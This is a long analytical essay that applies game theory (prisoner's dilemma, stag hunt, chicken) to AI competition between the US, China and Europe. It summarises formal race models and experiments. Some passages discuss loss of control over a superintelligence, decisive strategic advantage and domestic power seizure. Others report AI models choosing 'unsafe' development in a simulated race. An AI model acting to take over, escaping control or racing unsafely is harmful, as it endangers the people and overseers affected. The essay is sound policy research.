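# The prisoner's dilemma of the AI race: could the United States or Europe slow down without losing to China and Russia?

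## What is the prisoner's dilemma, and why is AI competition described as one?

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each of two players does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if both had shown restraint. Scholars of international relations have long used it to describe arms races, and over the past decade politicians, executives and researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States, Europe and China might all be safer if everyone developed AI more slowly, but each expects to fall behind if it slows down alone, so none of them does.

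The right advice depends on whether AI competition really is a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, appeals to caution achieve little, because being careful leaves a player worse off whatever the other one does. Two similar-looking games, the stag hunt and chicken, lead to quite different advice.

### The prisoners and their four payoffs

In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police arrest Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of possessing firearms, and they will get token sentences. Each has to decide without knowing what the other will do.

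| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | Token sentences for both | Long sentence for Tanya, freedom for Cinque |
| **Tanya confesses** | Freedom for Tanya, long sentence for Cinque | Prison for both, with early parole |

In the AI version, staying silent corresponds to holding back, which means developing at a pace that leaves time for safety. Confessing corresponds to racing, which means going as fast as possible. Game theorists have standard names for the four results, here from the point of view of one country:

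- T, the temptation: it races while its rival holds back.
- R, the reward: both hold back.
- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it holds back while its rival races.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if both countries rank these results T > R > P > S. Only the order matters, so nobody needs to quantify how bad losing would be.

If China holds back, the United States gets R by holding back too or T by racing, and T is better. If China races, the United States gets S by holding back or P by racing, and P is better. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for the United States, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race and both get P, although both would have preferred R.

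That result is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A country that stopped racing by itself would drop from P to S. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either country could move up from R to T by racing. An unenforced promise to hold back doesn't change this, since each side would still do better by breaking it. Better intelligence about the rival's plans wouldn't help either, because each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should race.

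### Stag hunt and chicken

A player in these games compares T with R to decide what to do if the rival holds back, and P with S to decide what to do if the rival races. Reversing either ranking produces a different game.

If R is greater than T, the game becomes a stag hunt, with the ordering R > T > P > S. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather share the stag, provided the others stay at their posts. The game is also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, and its outcome depends on trust. Neither side has a reason to cheat if both expect restraint, but if either expects the other to defect, both defect.

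Trust can fail even between players who want the same thing. In one version of the stag hunt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, catching the stag together is worth 4 to each hunter, catching a hare is worth 3, and waiting alone for the stag is worth 0. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats both possibilities as equally likely, goes after the hare, because it guarantees 3 while the stag is worth 2 on average.

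Reversing the second comparison instead gives the game of chicken, with the ordering T > R > S > P. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst result for both. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. AI competition would fit this game if two hurried programmes were so dangerous that each side would rather come second than have both hurry.

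| Game | Ordering | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Nash equilibria (without randomised choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Hold back | One races and the other holds back |

Much of the dispute over AI is about which row of this table applies. An adviser who believes the first row applies will want to win. If the second row applies, reassurance and inspection are useful. If the third applies, a government might try to convince its rival that it will never swerve, which is risky if the rival is trying to do the same.

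### From RAND to the arms race

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950 at RAND, a research organisation where mathematicians were studying military strategy. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not settle into the constant defection that the theory seemed to require. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, because players can reward and punish each other along the way. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though many accounts credit Tucker with it.

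W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, written for students of international relations, presents the prisoner's dilemma as a model of problems such as arms races. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the most influential account of why states get into such situations in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer often leaves other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, so Germany could feel threatened even if Britain intended no harm.

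Jervis treated only some arms races as prisoner's dilemmas. States that want only to be safe may well be in a stag hunt, where everyone's first choice is mutual disarmament and only fear prevents it. A prisoner's dilemma requires an offensive motive, because each side would rather be armed against a disarmed opponent than have both sides disarm.

Two of Jervis's historical cases resemble the argument about AI. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built and the advantages cancelled out. Building looked better each time. The memorandum left out the fourth case, in which neither country built and both saved the money. Jervis pointed out that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

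The other case is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme predicted near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Both camps were arguing about the size of S, which Jervis considered the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it can withstand being cheated. Otherwise, it has to move at the first sign of trouble.

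### How the framing reached AI

The most quoted line about the AI race comes from Vladimir Putin, who told a meeting of students on 1 September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". People usually leave out the rest of his remarks. AP's *Putin* (2017) reported that he also warned it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some outlets had wrongly turned this into a Russian plan to take over the world. The remark is weak evidence of Russia's intentions, but fairly good evidence of what a head of government thought was at stake.

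China's State Council had by then issued a more concrete national plan. Published in July 2017 and translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it opens with the aim of building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and admitted that China still trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also called for minimising risk and keeping AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", so a reader in Washington could see both that China was determined to win and that its government worried about safety.

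The American counterpart, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), came out in July 2025. Its introduction begins with "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In the White House (2025) press release, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". The plan's introduction names no opponent, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read this as a race with China, as did most people.

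Analysts applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI competition; none of these governments used it. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a formal model of two countries competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking work as well as people. By July 2026 the phrase had appeared in both American and Chinese news. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese account of a story by the American outlet Axios, called the position of the American AI companies a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any company or country that slowed down alone risked losing.

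When heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, answered that the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between the two camps because they thought both wanted to contain China. If that view is common in Beijing, even an American proposal to slow down could look hostile there, which would be an example of the security dilemma.

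### The argument, premise by premise

Put as strongly as possible, the case against slowing down runs:

1. Rivals will not stop. China, and perhaps Russia, will develop AI as fast as they can whatever the West does.
2. Being first brings a large and lasting gain, economic and military, at the expense of whoever comes second.
3. Slowing costs the lead, because rivals use the time to catch up and then to overtake.
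4. Therefore the West must race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that rejects the argument, quotes two of its more forceful defenders. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". On this view a treaty is unstable, because any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by breaking the agreement. Hunter Ash rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and never use it, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. But if completing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all thinking work, amounts to using it, the loser has no way to retaliate.

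If the first premise is true, the rival will race anyway, so only P and S matter and the comparison of T with R is irrelevant. The argument then resembles the railway memorandum of 1903, with mutual restraint missing from the options. Defenders can include mutual restraint and still reject it, but only if T > R for both sides, so that each would cheat on any deal that could not be verified.

The argument that the West must race also depends on a premise that usually goes unstated, which is that losing is worse than whatever a hurried race between two sides might bring (P is better than S). In a game of chicken, P is worse than S. All three numbered premises could then be true, with rivals that never stop, an enormous prize and every pause losing ground, and the conclusion would still be false.

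### Slowing what, and for what reason?

"Slowing AI" can mean at least three things. A government could slow the training of the strongest models, delay their public release, or restrict particular uses such as face recognition or automated hiring. Some reasons for doing so concern security. Abraham and colleagues list new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and the loss of control over an AI system. Other reasons are social or ethical, including fears about jobs and harms that are already occurring, such as biased algorithms, violations of privacy and copyright, and rising energy use.

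The race argument applies most strongly to training. A country's lead is the time its followers need to match what it can do now, and the leader stays ahead by training stronger models. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore most likely to hold for training. Loss of control would also begin there, so the strongest reason for slowing down and the strongest reason against it both apply to training.

Release is a separate decision, because a company can finish a model and hold it back. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost 20 years, 凤凰网科技 reported. A company that delays release loses revenue and users but keeps the capability. The delay may also protect its lead, since rivals find it harder to copy a model they cannot query. The White House plan let developers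 decide whether to release their models openly.

For most civilian uses the argument is weaker still. A European rule against biased hiring software does not speed up a laboratory in Beijing. The best reply is that heavy restrictions on use could further slow adoption in large organisations, such as those in health care, which the White House identified as the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI. The result would be lost growth at home, which a government can weigh against the harm prevented, as it does with any other regulation. Military uses are the exception. Putin predicted in the same 2017 talk that drones would decide future wars, and a country that renounced such weapons while its enemy built them would be in much the same position as Tanya when she stays silent and Cinque confesses.

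## Under what conditions is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether racing is each side's best choice depends on quantities such as how much more the winner gets than the loser, how much speed improves the chance of winning, and how dangerous a hurried programme is. People in the debate usually leave these vague. Abraham and colleagues gave each one a symbol in their 2025 model for RAND, which reduces the question to a single inequality.

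### One decision each

In the model, two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to hold back or race. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. Four numbers determine what each country can expect:

- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, which includes what a country gains by adopting the AGI that its rival built.
- x is the probability that a country comes first if it holds back while its rival races. It is below one half.
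- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI, and conflict between great powers.

If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. The four payoffs are then:

- T (race while the rival holds back) = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R (both hold back) = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P (both race) = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S (hold back while the rival races) = xA + (1 − x)B − c

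Suppose the rival holds back. Racing raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The gain from racing is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the country has to set the cost c against it:

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the rival races, the cost drops out, because both countries will bear it anyway:

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

This is always positive, so racing is always the best reply to racing. R is always greater than P by c. The type of game therefore depends on whether T is greater than R. It is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt if c is greater. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game.

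For example, let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. The gain from racing is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| Payoff | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| T: race while the rival holds back | 77 | 62 |
| R: both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| P: both race | 65 | 50 |
| S: hold back while the rival races | 53 | 38 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The expected cost c is the harm a disaster would do multiplied by how much racing raises its probability. If a disaster would cost each country 500, c = 5 means that racing adds one percentage point to its probability, and c = 20 means that it adds four. Two advisers could agree about the prize, the odds of winning and the size of the disaster, but still see different games because one puts the added risk at one percentage point and the other at four. The game changes at 2.4 percentage points, and nobody can currently estimate such a risk that precisely.

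Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the danger is relative to the gap between first and second place, and on how much speed helps. The overall size of the stakes doesn't matter, because multiplying A, B and c by ten leaves the game the same. Since x can't fall below zero, the gain from racing can't exceed half the gap, which is 30 in this example. If c is above 30, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma however much speed helps. A good second place has a similar effect. With B = 90, the gain from racing falls to 2, and even c = 5 makes the game a stag hunt.

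### Holding back alone

In this model, a country always does worse by holding back alone than by racing too. At c = 20, it gets 38 by holding back alone and 50 by racing. At c = 100, both countries expect a loss if they race (−30 each), but a country that held back alone would expect a larger one (−42). One racer is enough to impose the full loss c on both countries, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making itself any safer. A larger c gives a country more reason to make a deal, but no more reason to hold back first.

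This supports the race argument. If China will race whatever happens, then in the model the United States does best by racing too, even if its government is very frightened of AGI.

But the advice depends on two debatable assumptions about the cost. One is that two hurried programmes are no more dangerous than one. If the cost is instead 5 with one racer and 20 with two, the payoffs become T 77, R 70, S 53 and P 50. This is a game of chicken, in which each side does better to hold back if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a change would alter the game, but they don't analyse it.

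The other assumption is that both countries suffer the harm c even if the careful one gets to AGI first. It seems at least as natural to assume that the harm comes from the AGI that gets built, so that everyone avoids it if the careful country wins. Then a lone racer causes the harm only when it wins, which happens 70 percent of the time in the example. S becomes 58 − 0.7c, while P remains 70 − c. If c is above 40, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races. At c = 50 the payoffs are R 70, T 47, S 23 and P 20, so holding back is the dominant strategy.

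### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In the stag hunt version, whether a country should hold back depends on how likely its rival is to do the same. With c = 20, holding back gains 8 (70 instead of 62) if the rival also holds back and loses 12 (38 instead of 50) if the rival races. A country should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to hold back. In general, the required probability is the gain from racing divided by c. It is 20 percent at c = 60 and approaches 100 percent as c falls towards 12.

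Katzke and Futerman (2025) can therefore be right that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, even if both countries still race.

Even if the two governments trust each other, both will race if one of them thinks the danger is low. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. But if Washington thinks c is 5 and Beijing thinks it is 20, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but if Washington is racing, Beijing's best response is to race too.

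### Repeated decisions as AGI comes nearer

Governments can revise their choice every year. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain cooperation if the game has no known last round. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game, and a threat to race next year won't deter a rival if AGI arrives before then.

Abraham and colleagues therefore add a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If AGI arrives, the countries get the payoffs above. Otherwise, they collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play again. The interim return is C for each if both hold back and D for each if both race. If only one races, the racer gets F and the other gets E.

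They then test a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. Both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race for ever. The threat is credible, because racing is the best reply to a racer. A country compares two values:

- Keeping the deal: R + [p/(1 − p)]C
- Breaking it: (1 − p)T + p(F + P + [p/(1 − p)]D)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives. A country that breaks the deal gets T if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise it gets F once, and both countries race from then on.

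This example uses the prisoner's dilemma from the table, with c = 5, and adds invented interim returns of F = 4, C = 3, D = 2 and E = 1.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Value of keeping the deal | Value of breaking it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.0 | 86.0 | Keep |
| 30% | 77.0 | 74.7 | Keep |
| 50% | 73.0 | 74.0 | Break |
| 80% | 70.8 | 75.5 | Break |

A country that breaks the agreement while AGI is far away will probably be punished for many rounds before it benefits, but when AGI is close, a single round of racing may decide the contest. With these numbers, the agreement fails once the chance of AGI arriving in a given round exceeds about 43 percent. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while the danger still seemed remote, which is when governments would be least interested in negotiating one.

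The real position may be worse than the table suggests, because the model holds p constant, but p would presumably fall as the technology advanced. If both countries knew the round in which the deal would collapse, neither would have anything to lose by breaking it one round earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, back to the present. Uncertainty about the date would help sustain the deal.

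The threat of punishment is most effective over a long wait if C is greater than D, meaning that two patient countries earn more from ordinary AI in the interim than two hurried ones. This is far from obvious, because faster development also brings better products sooner. With C = 2 and D = 3 in the example, the strategy fails at every value of p. A country must also be able to detect that its rival has started racing, or it will never carry out the punishment.

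When c = 20, holding back is the best reply to holding back even in the last round, so the deal survives at any value of p. Using a later RAND model, Root (2026) similarly found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Skill, enmity and information

In the RAND model, a country is either careful or hasty. In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), developers choose how many precautions to take. That paper started much of the formal work on AI races.

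Each team in the model has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

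Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
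| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the race is safer when there is less enmity between the teams. It is also safer when skill counts for more in deciding who wins, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal.

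Surprisingly, knowing where its rivals stand can give a team more reason to cut precautions. If a team knows nothing about its position in the race, cutting a few precautions can improve its chances only slightly. But if it can see a rival just ahead or just behind, it knows that a small cut may decide the race.

When everyone's capability is known, a larger lead can also allow the leader to be safer. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by accepting a safety level below s − d, so winning is worth at most s − d to it, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up gains by overtaking if s × e is greater than d. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is therefore d/e, or full safety if d/e is higher than 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.4 allows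 a safety level of 0.4. Halving the enmity doubles that to 0.8, as would doubling the lead.

This supports the common argument for staying ahead that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to take precautions. It also counts against increasing hostility to stay ahead. The finding on information is a weaker guide to policy because it concerns knowledge of capabilities, not inspections of a rival's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

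*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. More competitors make the race worse in this model too. When the industry splits the same resources among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The RAND model also allows this, as the example with c = 100 showed. So seeing rational players race is not evidence that the prize is worth having.

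### Governments that care about relative power

In the models so far, a player cares about what it gets itself. Governments also care about how strong they are compared with their rivals. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, made this the basis of their case that the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. A country's security in their account is

U = m₁ − ψm₂

where m₁ is the capability of its own AI, m₂ is the capability of its rival's AI, and ψ (psi) measures rivalry. Precautions slow the growth of capability, so a country that pauses alone loses relative security. Catalini and colleagues conclude that both countries will cut safety to the minimum that still works.

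The formula leads to this conclusion largely because it has no term for the danger of a badly controlled AI. Catalini and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate risk while misalignment is a future one. But a government that gives the danger no weight will choose to race.

A fairer test is to add the same rivalry to the RAND payoffs, which do count the danger. If each country subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own (ψ = 0.5) in the stag hunt with c = 20, T becomes 62 − 19 = 43, R becomes 35, P becomes 25 and S becomes 7. The stag hunt is now a prisoner's dilemma, although the danger has not changed. With these numbers, any ψ above 0.25 is enough to cause the change.

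Rivalry has this effect because it widens the gap between winning and losing and makes a shared disaster count for less, since harm to the rival now partly offsets a government's own losses. At ψ = 1 the disaster drops out of the calculation. A government with those preferences would regard mutual ruin as a draw, and no agreement could leave both sides better off. Few governments would describe their aims that way, but modest rivalry is plausible, and it makes the prisoner's dilemma considerably more likely than it is under the original RAND numbers.

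Catalini and colleagues want democracies to change the payoffs by closing their markets to AI services that can't be proven to meet safety standards. A country or company would then lose customers by racing.

### How people play a simulated race

All these results assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other person.

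In every round, each player either held back by choosing "Safe" development, which moved them forward 1 step, or raced by choosing "Unsafe" development, which moved them forward 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Players also earned a few points per round, and racing always earned more than holding back.

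A winner who had raced could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had raced, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. Two players who held back in every round would earn 59 points each on average. Two who raced in every round would earn about 61 each in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. Mutual restraint was much better for both players in the two riskier versions, but the temptation to cheat was still strong. In a nine-round game with the 60 percent maximum, a player who raced just once against an opponent who never did would win the race and face less than a 7 percent risk of losing the prize to a setback.

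Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would race less when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants raced in 56 percent of rounds in both versions. They raced in 64 percent of rounds when the maximum risk was 10 percent, a version the researchers added later. The researchers also measured each participant's general appetite for risk with a choice of gambles before the race, but it did not predict how often that person raced.

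The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. In a regression that also controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of racing were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had raced in the previous round. People who raced in the first round also tended to race more later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind raced more after rounds in which both players had held back, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The findings on opponents and position also came from analyses the researchers chose after their original predictions failed, and these findings show associations, not causes.

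The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that both racing and restraint spread by imitation. Players who copy each other can stay out of a race if they both start carefully, much as in the repeated RAND game. It is unclear how far this applies to governments, because the players were strangers competing for a few pounds. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment lacked the shared danger that drives the RAND model.

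### How AI models play the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven AI models and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human participants.

| Player | Share of choices to race, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

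The humans played in more varied ways than most of the models, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, but most of the models used only a few. Claude Opus 5 raced on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and on almost none when it was 90 percent, while GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level. Of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 most resembled the humans in one respect, because its opponent's last move was the best predictor of its next move.

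Pham and colleagues gave some models instructions that described the executive running their company as cautious or fond of risk. Depending on the model, they raced 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious one. Among the humans, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game, but did so thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time, so a move can look sensible without reflecting any grasp of the strategic position.

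In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano raced in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its choices, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model raced steadily more as the number of players grew, whereas Armstrong and colleagues derived that danger rises with more competitors in most cases. But the trials were small, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players. The choice of model mattered far more than the number of rivals. A government that used AI players to simulate the race with China could get a cautious or a reckless opponent depending on which model it picked and how it worded the instructions.

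## Is the AI race really a different game?

The argument for racing holds only if racing is the better choice both when the rival holds back (T > R) and when it races (P > S). Since 2024, some philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have argued that this is false for the most advanced AI. Most of them deny that racing is better when the rival holds back. If they are right, the race is a stag hunt. In some models, holding back can also be better when the rival races (S > P), so it can make sense even against a rival that will never stop.

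### A prize that endangers the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from their opponents' beliefs. They assumed that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. They also assumed that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. They asked what such a government should expect if it raced.

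One danger of the race is war. An AI that could overcome all rivals would have to overcome their nuclear weapons too, so China or Russia would have good reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it was finished. A project that size would be very hard to hide. Rivals might hold off if they thought they could still win, but then the race would be close and the country building the AI might lose it.

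Another danger is losing control of the AI, which would be especially dangerous if the system could defeat the world's armies. A decisive lead would probably require a very sudden jump in capability, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But a sudden jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

The last danger is that an American project meant to protect democracy could end it at home, because the few people in charge would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

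All three dangers reduce T, the value of racing against a rival that holds back. Katzke and Futerman illustrated the result with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a stag hunt. (Their printed table swaps T and S, but that would make holding back the dominant strategy and contradict their text.)

In any stag hunt, a country should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs is

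(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With these payoffs, that is one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman concluded that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

This is too optimistic, because a decisive advantage also makes it worse to be the country that held back. If S is −20 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stay the same, the confidence needed rises to 72 percent. Another of their examples requires even more confidence. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent risk that China builds one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would stop only if the risk from China fell below 10 percent, so it would have to be more than 90 percent confident that China was holding back.

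The three dangers also don't apply equally to everyone. The people who would run the project might welcome the extra power, and China's leaders don't have a liberal democracy to protect. A government could accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still expect to control it.

The argument is also limited to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to build superintelligence. The kind of agreement they want could therefore allow continued competition over chips, commercial models and AI adoption.

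### How likely does disaster have to be?

Hunter Ash, who rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, argued that mutual restraint could work only if the probability of disaster were "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers him with a simple model. If neither country builds a superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If one is built, its maker loses control of it with probability p, and both countries get the disaster payoff D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are therefore:

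- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- P = pD
- S = −(1 − p)W + pD

T is less than R if p is greater than W/(W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the loss in a disaster. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is correct only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is nine times as bad, the game becomes a stag hunt once p exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

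The essay also distinguishes between building nuclear weapons and firing them. In its example, a country pays 1 to build the weapons and can take 2 from an unarmed rival, which gives a prisoner's dilemma. Firing first is a stag hunt, because the other side will retaliate. Ash had said that building a superintelligence amounts to firing it, which the essay argues makes the AI race more like the stag hunt. The two AI columns below apply the essay's formulas with W = 1 and D = −9.

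| Payoff | Building nuclear weapons | Firing them | AI, 5% risk of disaster | AI, 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | −2 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | −1 | −4 | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| S | −2 | −5 | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10 percent or more. If they also think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a mutual pause to racing alone.

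How much the loser loses doesn't affect the level of risk at which the stag hunt begins, because a country that races alone can't lose. So fear of a Chinese victory, however strong, can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it makes mutual restraint harder to achieve. With the original payoffs and a 20 percent risk, a country needs to be 44 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that rises to 71 percent. The required confidence is also very high when the risk is just above the threshold, reaching 90 percent at an 11 percent risk with the original payoffs.

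The main weakness is the value of W. One reader commented that winning could be at least as good as a disaster would be bad, if the winner could shape the whole future. If winning is twice as good as a disaster is bad, T is greater than R until the risk reaches 67 percent. The reader added that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost for ever. The essay's author replied that government leaders don't take such things into account, though heads of AI companies might.

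There may also be no dilemma. If the winner gains more than the loser loses, and the risk of disaster is low enough, both countries prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call this deadlock. For example, if the loser loses half of what the winner gains, and a disaster is still nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a deadlock when the risk is below about 2.7 percent. Someone who thinks AI is safe and will enrich almost everyone probably has this game in mind. They have no reason to want a treaty, even one that everybody would keep.

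### What is mutual restraint worth?

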